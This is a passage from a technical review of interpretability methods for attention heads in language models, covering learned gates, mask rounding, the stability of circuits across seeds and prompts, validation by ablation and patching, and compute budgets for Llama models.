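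Li and Janson expected deterministic gates to get stuck at partial strength. That is less likely here because the penalty acts on $w_h$ instead of on the gate. The penalty's gradient on $w_h$ has a constant size $|\lambda|$, while the opposing gradient from the loss has size $s\,g(1-g)$, where $g$ is the gate's value and $s$ is how steeply the loss falls as the gate opens. If $s$ is constant and the penalty pushes the gate to close, the two gradients balance only where $g(1-g) = |\lambda|/s$. Since $g(1-g)$ is never above 0.25, any head with $s$ below $4|\lambda|$ closes. With $|\lambda| = 0.1$, a head with $s = 1$ settles at 0.89, and a head with $s = 0.3$ closes.

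One weakness is that the class a head receives can depend on where its gate starts. In the same calculation, the forces for the head with a slope of 1 also balance at 0.11, and a gate that starts below that point will close even though the head is useful.

### Which heads the tasks need

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Their tasks were mathematics problems with worked solutions, syntax tests, and commonsense questions, and they used ten random seeds for each combination of model and task.

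In mathematics, 52.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, compared with 25.6% in syntax and 27.4% in commonsense reasoning. The share of irrelevant heads was 39.0% in mathematics, 63.0% in syntax and 64.6% in commonsense. Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of multi-step problems. But producing a worked solution also requires reading English and writing mathematical notation, so many of the facilitating heads may not be specific to mathematics. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* uses a narrower definition, counting a head as task-specific only if removing it hurts one task and barely affects unrelated ones.

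The score distributions were very similar across models, with an average correlation of 99.2%. Because the models have different numbers of heads, these correlations must compare the overall spread of scores, so they don't show that corresponding heads have the same role.

The roles of individual heads varied greatly between seeds. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one seed, but few were in all ten. Each cell below gives the percentage of heads with that role in all seeds, then in at least one.

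| Task and role | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, facilitating | 1.2 / 72.1 | 1.5 / 67.9 | 0.7 / 72.8 | 1.4 / 68.5 |
| Syntax, interfering | 0.2 / 57.2 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 0.0 / 56.1 | 0.0 / 59.2 |
| Commonsense, facilitating | 3.9 / 56.6 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.7 / 60.3 |
| Commonsense, interfering | 0.0 / 41.0 | 0.0 / 52.4 | 0.0 / 55.7 | 0.6 / 22.2 |
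| Mathematics, facilitating | 38.3 / 81.1 | 24.6 / 75.1 | 18.3 / 74.4 | 25.3 / 75.0 |
| Mathematics, interfering | 0.4 / 26.0 | 1.3 / 13.8 | 0.1 / 47.2 | 1.0 / 21.2 |

About 70% of heads facilitate syntax in at least one of ten seeds, and about 1% do so in all ten. These figures are closer to what independent draws would produce than to what a fixed set of heads would produce. If every head had an independent 25.6% chance of facilitating syntax in each seed, about 95% would do so at least once and practically none would do so every time. If every seed returned the same heads, both figures would be 25.6%. Far more heads are consistent for mathematics, with 18% to 38% facilitating in every seed.

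### Checks by ablation and patching

To test the classes, Nam and colleagues started from the $G^+$ gates, took heads in descending order of each score, and compared the log-probability of the target text with the gates set to 0 and to 1. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, switching off irrelevant heads barely changed it, and switching off interfering heads raised it until no strongly interfering heads remained.

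This confirms that each gate is set in the right direction, given the other gates. The baseline is the gated model, in which most interfering heads are already closed, so the test does not establish that removing one from the intact model would help. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that harmful heads exist. It found that ablating a sparse set of heads can significantly improve performance on a given task without further training. It explains this theoretically using a simplified attention model in which different tasks compete for the same heads.

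Nam and colleagues also compared their scores with activation patching in the instruction-tuned 3B model. They used six word tasks, such as giving an antonym, with ten solved examples in each prompt. To corrupt the prompts, they shuffled the example answers. They then patched in clean activations to see which heads restored the right answer. They made a similar comparison using heads that earlier patching work had linked to abstract patterns, such as ABA.

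A head might be idle in one run and needed in another, so the comparison used each head's highest facilitation score over 10 fits for each word task and 20 for each pattern task. Heads identified by patching scored significantly higher than the others on both kinds of task ($p < 10^{-8}$ and $p < 10^{-15}$). But taking the maximum makes high scores common. In the ten-seed experiments, more than half of all heads reached 0.5 at least once, for every model and task. The comparison therefore supports a tendency across many heads, but a high maximum is weak evidence about any single head.

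### Several circuits or an unstable search?

Nam and colleagues conclude that models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head may help or interfere depending on which others are active. Their conclusion is plausible because small differences determine which of two redundant heads a learned mask keeps.

When heads are redundant, the same head can be classed as facilitating or interfering depending on the gates' starting values. Suppose two heads each add 1 to an output that should equal 1, so the loss is $(m_1+m_2-1)^2$. If the gates start at 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is already zero, and a small push up or down moves both gates almost equally. The first head's gate stays higher in both fits, so that head counts as facilitating and the second as interfering. Starting at 0.3 and 0.7 reverses the labels.

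The search could also produce the variation. It takes a limited number of steps on a loss with many local minima, and if a useful head's gate starts too low, the gate may close permanently. Different starting points would then give different sets of heads, some worse than others.

To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could round each seed's gates to 0 or 1 and compare how the resulting circuits perform on new prompts. If circuits with little overlap perform equally well, the model contains several sufficient circuits, even if the search finds them haphazardly. If performance varies and the best circuits resemble each other, the search is the more likely cause of the differences. Longer training and more prompts should reduce variation that comes from the search.

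Another test is to look for heads that can substitute for each other. If heads A and B are interchangeable, each seed should keep exactly one of them. Two unrelated heads that each survive in half the seeds would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of showing this pattern in all ten seeds. But Llama-3.1-8B has so many pairs of heads that about 500 could show it by chance, so researchers would have to check each candidate pair by ablating the two heads separately and together.

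Agreement between seeds does not by itself show that there is only one circuit. In *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, the circuits from five seeds included 180 different heads in total, and 149 of these were in at least four of the circuits. The selected components closely matched a ranking by attribution scores. Two interchangeable heads can get similar scores every time, so a method that follows such a ranking may consistently keep both or drop both. *Certified Circuits* (2026) raised the overlap between seeds above 0.95 in an image model by using 1,000 random deletions from the data in each run. Combining so many variants can give a reproducible answer even if the model has several circuits.

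### A successor with more consistent roles

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, adapted causal head gating to study why models answer questions when they should say they don't know. They worked with ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and gated MLPs as well as heads. Instead of the next-token loss, they used a margin, which is the highest logit of any token that would begin an answer minus the highest logit of any token that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". Training rewarded a high margin on answerable questions and a low one on unanswerable questions.

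The researchers did ten runs per model, each from a random start. They gated only the 72 to 87 components that looked most relevant in the intact model and left the rest open. They included a component in the circuit only if it had the same role in at least eight of the ten runs. The circuits contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the roles do not depend on their starting point, partly because about 80% of the gates ended below 0.1 or above 0.9. But a gate could end at 0.99 in one run and 0.01 in the next, so extreme values don't show that the runs agree. The eight-of-ten rule also excludes inconsistent components as irrelevant, which makes the remaining circuit look stable.

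The researchers got better evidence by testing the initial selection, gating up to four times as many candidates in three models. In Gemma-3-4B, this covered nearly all of the roughly 300 components. For each role, the components found with the larger pools overlapped with the original ones by at least 0.88 (the number shared divided by the number of distinct components across both sets).

The different loss may explain some of the contrast with Nam and colleagues' results. Suppose two heads each add 4 to the logit difference between the right token and its only rival. The next-token loss is 0.0003 with both heads, 0.018 with one and 0.693 with neither. One head is nearly enough, so a small push can decide which one stays. With a margin loss, each head always contributes 4, so both stay. Refitting Nam and colleagues' tasks with a margin loss would test this explanation, although a margin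 loss may also be easier to optimise.

The classes only partly predicted the effects of ablation on new data. Nguyen and colleagues used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to measure how well the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions. Removing components whose gates had stayed open under pressure to close lowered AUROC by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.069 for random components. This fits the facilitating class. Removing components whose gates had stayed closed under pressure to open, which correspond to the interfering class, should have raised AUROC but lowered it by 0.03. The training loss rewards a larger average gap between the two kinds of question, which may not improve the separation.

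### Separating instructions from examples

A facilitating head may help a model recognise the task or carry it out, and causal head gating does not show which. If a prompt contains ten pairs of antonyms and a new word, the model has to work out that the task is to give an antonym, and then produce one. Nam and colleagues' *contrastive* version tries to separate the two by using another prompt format, which describes the task in words and gives one example. One set of gates learns to keep performance on one format and destroy it on the other:

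$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}(\text{retained format}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{forgotten format}).$$

Pushing the gates towards 0 closes heads that the retained format does not need. The researchers trained the gates on five of the six word tasks and tested them on the sixth, in both directions.

Accuracy on the held-out task collapsed in the forgotten format. This alone is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, since removing enough important heads will ruin performance on almost any task. Accuracy in the retained format often stayed high, which is stronger evidence. For forming plurals, gates trained to forget instructions lowered accuracy from 98% to 0% on instruction prompts, but only from 98% to 92% on example prompts.

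The separation was much worse in the opposite direction. Gates trained to forget examples lowered example accuracy on plurals from 98% to 0%, but also lowered instruction accuracy from 98% to 21%. Nam and colleagues count three of the six tasks as robust when instructions were retained and four when examples were retained. Only two tasks, translating English into French and changing the tense of verbs, were robust in both directions. The antonym task, which the paper uses to motivate the method, was robust in neither.

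Nam and colleagues suggest that some heads help both to understand the task and to carry it out. The objective may also contribute to the failures, because it keeps rewarding forgetting after the model has stopped giving the right answer. Lowering the right answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% on the forgotten format improves the objective by 4.6, while lowering it from 90% to 30% on the retained format worsens it by only 1.1. The search can therefore improve the objective overall even when it damages the retained format.

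### Using the classes to change a model

In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026), Ren, Li and colleagues used causal head gating to reduce confident errors. They sorted a model's answers by correctness and by whether the model gave them a probability of at least 0.5. They then fitted separate gates for each group, using the model's own answers as the target and typically fewer than 50 examples in total.

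Heads that facilitate confident wrong answers were a poor target for removal. Llama-3.1-8B originally scored about 60% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge. Removing all of these heads reduced its accuracy to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of them are presumably necessary for answering questions at all.

Ren and colleagues also changed the taxonomy. They describe a head as interfering if its gate closes when pushed to close and stays open when pushed to open, which is how Nam and colleagues define an irrelevant head. Removing the heads labeled interfering for confident correct answers cut accuracy to about 43%. Removing irrelevant heads should not cause such a loss, so gates fitted on so few examples may not show which heads are irrelevant across the whole test.

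The final method removes only six to eight heads, chosen from those that facilitate confident errors and those that do not facilitate confident correct answers. It kept accuracy at 61%, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.049, compared with 0.057 for temperature scaling, which adjusts the output probabilities without changing any heads. This difference of 0.008 is smaller than the new method's reported spread of 0.009.

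### When one fit is enough

A single fit is enough for other studies, which need to know only which heads can be removed or only which heads cause an unwanted behaviour. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) looks for heads that a task can do without, using straight-through gates that start almost fully open. It keeps the gates that achieved the lowest perplexity relative to the intact model on any training batch, a rule that may favour gates that happened to be evaluated on an easy batch. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for heads that cause an unwanted influence of the context. Its penalty favours switching off as few heads as possible, which corresponds to the push towards 1.

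The gates in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) switch each head between its activations from two runs, a clean one and one in which the researchers injected an artificial signal whose position the model could report. A learned mask selected 32 heads in each of three models, or about 3% to 4% of the total. On new trials, giving these heads their activations from the clean run made the models more likely to report nothing. Inserting activations from the injected run into the clean run produced more reports of a position. The researchers selected the heads separately for each direction, so the two sets may differ.

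### DuoAttention: restricting a head's view

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, use gates to reduce the memory that long texts require. A language model stores a key and a value for every earlier token, and the storage grows with the length of the text. Many heads draw mainly on the most recent tokens and on *attention sinks*, the first few tokens, which attract attention regardless of their content. These heads could work with a small store of fixed size. To find them, the method mixes two versions of the same head's output:

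$$m_h\, r_h^{\text{full}} + (1-m_h)\, r_h^{\text{restricted}} .$$

Here the replacement value is the head's own output when it attends only to the sinks and the recent tokens. A head with a closed gate may therefore still be essential for processing nearby words.

Every gate starts at 1. The training prompts are long texts with ten random passkeys hidden in them, and the model must repeat the passkeys at the end. The loss is the squared difference between the final hidden states of the gated and intact models on the passkey tokens, plus 0.05 times the sum of the gates. The method uses no interfering class because the gated model is trained to reproduce the intact model.

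Training takes 2,000 steps and several hours on eight GPUs. Ordinary text gives a weak signal because nearby words are enough to predict most tokens. On Mistral-7B, training on passkeys identified the necessary heads much better than training on ordinary text, and also better than reading attention patterns.

After training, Xiao and colleagues rank the gates and use full attention for the top 25% of heads in Llama-2-7B and the top 50% in Llama-3-8B. The share is larger in Llama 3 partly because several heads use the same keys and values, so a single gate controls the whole group. These shares were enough in the tests, but the researchers chose the cut-off, so the percentages aren't evidence of a natural boundary between two kinds of head.

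With these settings, Llama-3-8B could retrieve a fact from texts of up to about a million tokens. In Llama-3-70B, restricting half the gated groups lowered accuracy on MMLU from 79.38% to 79.35% and on a programming test from 47.85% to 47.09%. Restricting all heads to sinks and recent tokens, with the same memory budget, reduced the programming score to 5.57%. The method cut memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 and sped up text generation by a factor of up to 2.18.

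*ZigzagAttention* (2025) notes that applying a cut-off to each head's gate separately is likely to leave both retrieval and streaming heads in the same layer. DuoAttention therefore keeps two key-value caches in each layer and computes attention separately for the two kinds of head, while *ZigzagAttention* aims to give each layer only one kind.

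## Do the results of a soft mask hold when heads are fully switched off?

DuoAttention trains on a blend of each head's outputs in two modes, but afterwards runs each head fully in one mode. Claims about ablation require the same step, because a gate of 0.6 leaves a head partly on. *Binarising* a mask turns each gate into an on-off choice, usually with a cut-off. The resulting model may never have been run during training, so its loss can differ from that of the soft-masked model.

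### The rounding gap

Suppose training ends with a gate of 0.6 for head A and 0.4 for head B, and researchers keep only heads with a gate above 0.5. This rounds A's gate to 1 and B's to 0. If A and B are the cooperating heads from the earlier toy model, rounding lowers the output from 0.24 to 0. If they are the redundant heads, it raises the output from 0.76 to 1.

Rounding can also change a model's answer. Suppose the rest of the model favours the wrong name by 2 logits, while head A adds 1 logit in favour of the right name and head B adds 4. The loss below is the negative log-probability of the right name when the model chooses between only these two names.

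| Gates (A, B) | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model: (1, 1) | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| Soft mask: (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Rounded mask: (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.31 |
| Head B only: (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0.13 |

The model produces the right name with the soft mask but the wrong one after the mask is rounded. Rounding also keeps the less useful head. This can happen if training stops before the gates settle, because a gate's value then still depends partly on its initial value.

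*S2HPruner* (2024) studies this problem, known as the discretization gap, in network pruning, and points out that the gap can differ between soft masks that round to the same binary mask. Gates of 0.9 and 0.1 also round to (1, 0), but they give a logit difference of −0.7, so rounding changes it by only 0.3 instead of 1.2. The answer is wrong both before and after rounding, so a small gap does not mean the circuit is good. The paper's remedy is to train the binary network to imitate the soft one. That suits compression better than interpretability, where the weights should stay fixed.

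The cut-off is not always 0.5. With the settings used earlier to illustrate hard concrete gates, Haider and colleagues' rule keeps every gate with $\log\alpha$ above −1.60. A gate with $\log\alpha = -1.5$ has a median value of only about 0.01 in training, but binarising sets it to 1.

### Making training resemble the final test

Annealing lowers the temperature during training, so each gate approaches 0 or 1 before it is rounded. If a gate is $\sigma(w/T)$, $w = 0.4$ and $w = -0.4$ give gates of 0.60 and 0.40 at a temperature of 1, but 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. In the example, this would lower the logit difference to about −0.95 during training, and the higher loss would push head B's gate back up. The temperature must fall slowly enough for training to adjust the gates.

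Hard concrete gates and uniform gradient sampling switch some heads fully off during training. Other heads may be partly on in the same run, so even these methods rarely test the final combination of on and off heads.

A straight-through mask avoids the gap between soft masks in training and hard masks in testing, although its gradients are still biased. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, every forward pass switches on exactly the $k$ highest-scoring heads and switches off the rest, as in the final test. The backward pass uses soft scores, with a temperature that falls from 1.0 to 0.1.

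The binary mask needs its own test. Gao and colleagues also train with on-off masks, then use bisection, halving the range of possible sizes at each step, to find the number of units at which the circuit exactly reaches the target loss. The size they report is therefore that of a circuit with no partly open gates. Bisection could miss a smaller circuit, because the loss may not fall steadily as units are added back.

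### Activations the model never meets

A half-open gate can also produce an activation that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a head outputs $+1$ when the answer is the first name and $-1$ when it is the second, and the replacement value comes from a prompt with the opposite answer. A gate of 0.5 then gives an output of 0, which the head never produces normally. Later layers were not trained on this value, so the loss at a gate of 0.5 may be a poor guide to the loss with the head fully on or off.

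Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, distinguish harmless departures from "pernicious" ones. A departure is harmless if it does not affect later computation. For example, if later layers use only the sign of the head's output, halving $+1$ to $+0.5$ changes nothing. A pernicious departure activates a pathway that normal inputs do not, or changes behaviour in a way the test does not cover. Which departures matter depends on the claim researchers want to make.

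Switching heads fully off removes half-strength outputs but not unnatural combinations of outputs. Suppose two heads each output one number, and their natural pairs of outputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Taking the first number from the pair (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that patching some coordinates but not others will eventually produce values outside the natural range, unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinates. Replacing one head's output while leaving its neighbours unchanged is a patch of this kind.

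Optimisation can worsen the problem by favouring interventions that use idle pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models. These pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu then applied distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction in a model's activations and patches only the part of the activation along it. On a task about gender, 81% to 100% of the successful patches worked mainly through the planted pathways. DAS still succeeded when Liu prevented it from using the directions the model actually used. The experiment does not show how common such pathways are in unmodified models.

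### When the training objective inflates an effect

*Whose Effect Is It?* tests DAS in unmodified models by comparing it with patching the whole activation at the same place. Patching the whole activation involves no learning, so it shows what the network itself transmits there. The direction DAS learns is only part of that activation, yet patching that direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation.

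A two-dimensional example shows how this is possible. Suppose that switching prompts changes the activation by $(1, 0)$, and that the gradient of the output is $(1, 1)$. Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching only the part along the direction halfway between these two vectors changes it by 1.207, and patching the remaining part changes it by −0.207. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. An objective that rewards ever larger effects will select such a part.

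The study trained DAS on the last activation before the output in fourteen models. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of patching the whole activation, depending on the model. When DAS was instead trained to match the whole-activation effect, the result was typically within 3.0% of it. Inside six small models, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations.

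On one benchmark's held-out test prompts, DAS still exceeded the whole-activation effect in 223 of the 224 cases where a single direction could clearly do so. Testing on held-out prompts reveals overfitting to particular prompts, but not a shift that works on all of them.

Head gates are less able to inflate effects because a gate can only keep or replace a head's output, and cannot define a new direction that mixes several heads. If the two numbers in the example came from two separate heads, patching the first would give 1 and patching the second would give 0, so no set of gates could have a larger effect than patching both heads.

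The additive argument carries over, at least to patching within one layer, where each head occupies its own part of the layer's stacked outputs. If patching one head has an effect of 3 and patching another has an effect of −1, patching both has an effect of 2, and an objective that rewards a larger effect will select only the first head. Its effect of 3 is real, but the intact model uses both heads, so the larger effect is not evidence of a better explanation. The same comparison is therefore useful for gates, to check whether the selected heads have a larger effect than all the heads patched together. According to the study, its numbers come from patching and do not carry over to ablation.

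### Many circuits pass the same test

More than one binary mask may reproduce the same behaviour. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP on the connections between components and set every excluded connection to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty on that circuit's connections.

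On IOI, the first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every test prompt. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and their accuracies ranged from 91.3% to 100%.

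The penalty was not the main cause. In 20 IOI runs that differed only in their random starting values, the circuits averaged 987 connections, but only 20 appeared in every circuit. This is partly due to the number of runs, since a connection with a 90% chance of being selected in each run would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time. But 6,560 connections appeared in at least one run, and these appeared in only three runs on average.

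The choice of objective also affects how much the circuits vary. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with two objectives. The least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34.0% when the circuits had to match the full model's output distribution, but by 6.4% when they only had to favour the right answer. The stricter objective rules out more alternatives, so some of the variety arises because favouring the right answer is a loose requirement.

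One of their smaller circuits, with only three connections, reached 86.7% accuracy on IOI, but probably not by the mechanism that the intact model relies on. Its path runs from the input through the first MLP to a head in the eleventh layer, and from there to the output. That head is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied, which lowers the logit of the correct name in the intact model. On its own, it may succeed by lowering the logit of the repeated name more than that of the other name.

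Chen and colleagues report that removing any one of these connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or above, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The first result is surprising because the connections form a chain, so one cut should break it. Searches that avoided all three connections failed on IOI as a whole but succeeded when the researchers treated its two word orders as separate tasks.

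These overlaps concern connections, and two circuits can connect the same heads in different ways. The variation between seeds in causal head gating is more direct evidence about heads.

### Variation with data and settings

Gradient-based circuits also depend on the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested EAP-IG on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 datasets and found a circuit for each. The average overlap between two circuits (shared connections divided by all connections in either) was 0.561, compared with 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts instead.

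Some of the variation between prompts comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For plain gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise.

Changing the method's settings had a larger effect, with overlaps as low as 0.071 in the instruction-tuned Llama model. But that figure came from circuits of nine and six connections that shared one. Circuits this small disagreed with the full model on about 70% or more of IOI prompts, so there is little reason to expect two of them to overlap. Another low figure, 0.086, came from circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared three. The difference in size alone would have kept their overlap below 0.36.

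Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of 0.8 under resampling as a provisional minimum for calling a circuit stable. They caution that instability does not prove a model has several valid circuits, because it can also come from small samples and inaccurate estimates.

A better estimate removes some of the instability. EAP-IG multiplies a component's total change in activation by its average gradient. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step. Suppose the gradient is 1 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, and the activation rises by 4, all in the second half. EAP-IG gives a score of $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, but the new method gives 0, which is right because the activation changed only when it had no influence. Across four models, circuits found from different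 samples of 1,000 prompts agreed at least as well under the new method as under EAP-IG, and often better.

Prompt wording still caused differences. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. A single mask trained on both groups would combine two circuits and might fail on a third kind of sentence.

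### Held-out prompts and matched controls

Heads selected for their large effects on a set of prompts will show large effects on those prompts partly by luck. Huang therefore chose five heads of GPT-2 small using half of a set of 200 copying prompts and measured them on the other half. The ranking of all 144 heads barely changed between the halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

Ablating almost any head may do some damage, so Huang compared the five selected heads with 1,000 random groups of five heads, and with another 1,000 groups that had the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five. Matching by layer matters because four of the selected heads were in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the model. The effect of ablating a group is the drop in the log-probability of the correct word.

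| Heads | Average effect per head | Middle 90% of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random groups | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched groups | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control group matched the selected heads, which gives $p = 0.001$, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws. However, the evidence that the heads were specific to copying was weak. Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic prompts from their effect on copying and compared the difference with that of random heads. The result was $p = 0.078$, and it weakened to $p = 0.274$ in a larger run with 500 prompts. The five heads matter for copying, but they may simply matter for most tasks. (In DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass the specificity test.)

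The metric must also be sensitive to partial damage. GPT-2 small copied the right word 99.5% of the time, so accuracy could miss substantial damage. If ablation lowers the right word's probability from 90% to 55%, the top answer stays the same, but the log-probability falls by 0.49. Huang therefore used log-probability throughout.

### Testing the set and its complement

Huang's figures average the effects of ablating heads one at a time, so they do not show the effect of ablating all five together. Xu (2026) tests joint ablation directly in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*. Xu groups heads that tend to focus their attention on the same prompts, ablates a whole group, and compares the damage with that from ablating five random groups of the same size. Xu calls this a closure test.

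In OLMo 1B, ablating a group of five first-layer heads raised the loss on a synthetic copying task by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random groups from that layer. Ablating all 16 heads in the layer raised it by 1.78, so the five accounted for essentially all of the layer's contribution. But the intact model was only 1.0% accurate on this task, so the result is weak evidence of how a model performs a task well.

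The test also rejected a plausible group. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward "experts", the grouping was $3.05$ standard deviations above chance. But ablating the group lowered the loss, so the behaviour did not depend on these heads even though they were active together.

Xu recommends checking several metrics because the same ablation can look weak on one and strong on another. In Pythia 1B on ordinary text, the selected group's effect was 1.95 standard deviations from the control average when measured by loss, and 52.5 when measured by the correct token's logit. With only five control groups, the standard deviation itself is uncertain, so scores as large as 52.5 should not be taken literally.

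Ablating everything outside the set tests whether the set is sufficient. Chen and colleagues ran this test on their first IOI circuit and also ran the reverse, ablating the circuit itself. The circuit scored 100% alone, and everything outside it scored 46.2%, close to guessing. That low score does not show that the rest of the model contributes nothing, because the rest included 93% of the connections in their second circuit, which also scored 100% alone. The few connections the two circuits share may be essential, or other connections outside the first circuit may interfere.

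### What formal methods can guarantee

All of these tests use a finite number of prompts and ablations, whereas Hadad and colleagues use formal verification to cover a continuous range of inputs. They join the circuit and the full model into one network and use verification software to check whether any input in the range makes the two outputs differ by more than a chosen tolerance. If the software proves that no such input exists, the circuit is faithful throughout the range. A similar construction covers every replacement value that inputs in the range could produce in the excluded components.

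The guarantee holds only within that range, which is typically a small neighbourhood around particular images. The experiments used the small image classifiers standard in verification research, not language models. Text is also harder to cover, because most points in a small neighbourhood around a token's embedding correspond to no word, and most paraphrases fall outside it.

*Certified Circuits* offers a different guarantee, for larger image models trained on ImageNet. It certifies that the decision to include a component would stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset, and it abstains on borderline components. The resulting selection is stable but can still leave out a redundant component.

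For language models, the nearest equivalent is a stress test. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces. For each input, the output must be preserved when the pieces that the input does not need are removed, in any combination and to any degree. During training, the method searches for the combination that damages the output most. The search may miss the worst case, so passing the test does not prove that the output would be preserved under every removal. The same idea would work for a head mask, by keeping the selected heads' gates at 1 and using gradient descent to look for settings of the other gates that break the behaviour.

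## Which method fits which budget on a large model?

Measuring the exact effect of every head in Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompt pairs takes about 100,000 forward passes, which a modern GPU can finish in minutes. Researchers who study whole heads can therefore often skip the approximations. Approximations become worthwhile when the model is larger, there are many prompts, or the parts under study are smaller than heads. They also help researchers find a set of heads that works on its own.

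### A worked budget

The table gives the compute for 100 prompt pairs on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 heads, and Llama-3.1-70B, with 5,120. The unit is one forward pass on one prompt. The sums rest on these assumptions:

- Each prompt has 100 tokens, and a backward pass counts as two forward passes.
- The replacement value is the head's activation on the contrasting prompt. Two forward passes per pair store the activations on both prompts.
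- Joint path integration uses five points. Head-by-head path integration uses ten points per head, each with its own forward and backward pass.
- In the second-order correction, all heads share the first backward pass, and each then needs one more.
- Gates train for 1,000 steps on batches of 20 pairs, with one forward and one backward pass per pair. The contrasting activations and the intact model's predictions come from storage.
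- A forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter and token, and a GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Activations in memory | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sweep, one head at a time | 102,600 (7 minutes) | 512,200 (5 hours) | One layer at a time | Exact effect of each head |
| Attribution patching | 400 (2 seconds) | 400 (14 seconds) | All layers | Estimated effect of each head |
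| Path integration, all heads together | 1,700 (7 seconds) | 1,700 (1 minute) | All layers | Score for each head that partly reflects joint effects |
| Path integration, head by head | 3,072,200 (3.4 hours) | 15,360,200 (6.2 days) | All layers | Closer estimate of each head's effect |
| Second-order correction, head by head | 205,200 (14 minutes) | 1,024,400 (10 hours) | All layers, plus the first backward pass | Corrected estimate of each head's effect |
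| Learned gates, one fit | 60,200 (4 minutes) | 60,200 (35 minutes) | All layers | One set of heads |
| Learned gates, five seeds | 300,200 (20 minutes) | 300,200 (2.9 hours) | All layers | Five sets to compare |

The times are in GPU-hours, so spreading the larger model over eight GPUs would shorten the wait without reducing the total GPU-hours. They also assume well-batched code. *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives a figure of about 25 GPU-days per task for head-by-head path integration on Llama-3.1-8B, so real runs can take far longer.

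Two of the assumptions overestimate the compute needed. About half of a backward pass's arithmetic computes gradients for the weights, which none of these methods uses. If the software skips this work, a backward pass takes close to the same compute as a forward pass. An exact sweep can also save about half its compute by starting each run at the ablated head's layer, since ablating a head leaves all earlier layers unchanged.

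Both head-by-head approximations take more compute than the exact sweep. Learned gates are harder to rank because their compute depends on the number of training steps, not the number of heads. One fit takes as much compute as patching 600 heads on all 100 pairs. Fitting five seeds takes as much as patching 3,000 heads, which is more than an exact sweep of the smaller model but less than an exact sweep of the larger one.

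The estimates for the gate methods depend most on the assumptions. A larger model may need more steps, and many methods need more fits. Causal head gating, which uses ten seeds with three fits each, would take 1.8 million passes at this length. Uniform gradient sampling would also take 1.8 million passes, with just one seed, at Li and Janson's settings of 10,000 steps on 60 copies.

### An exact sweep in practice

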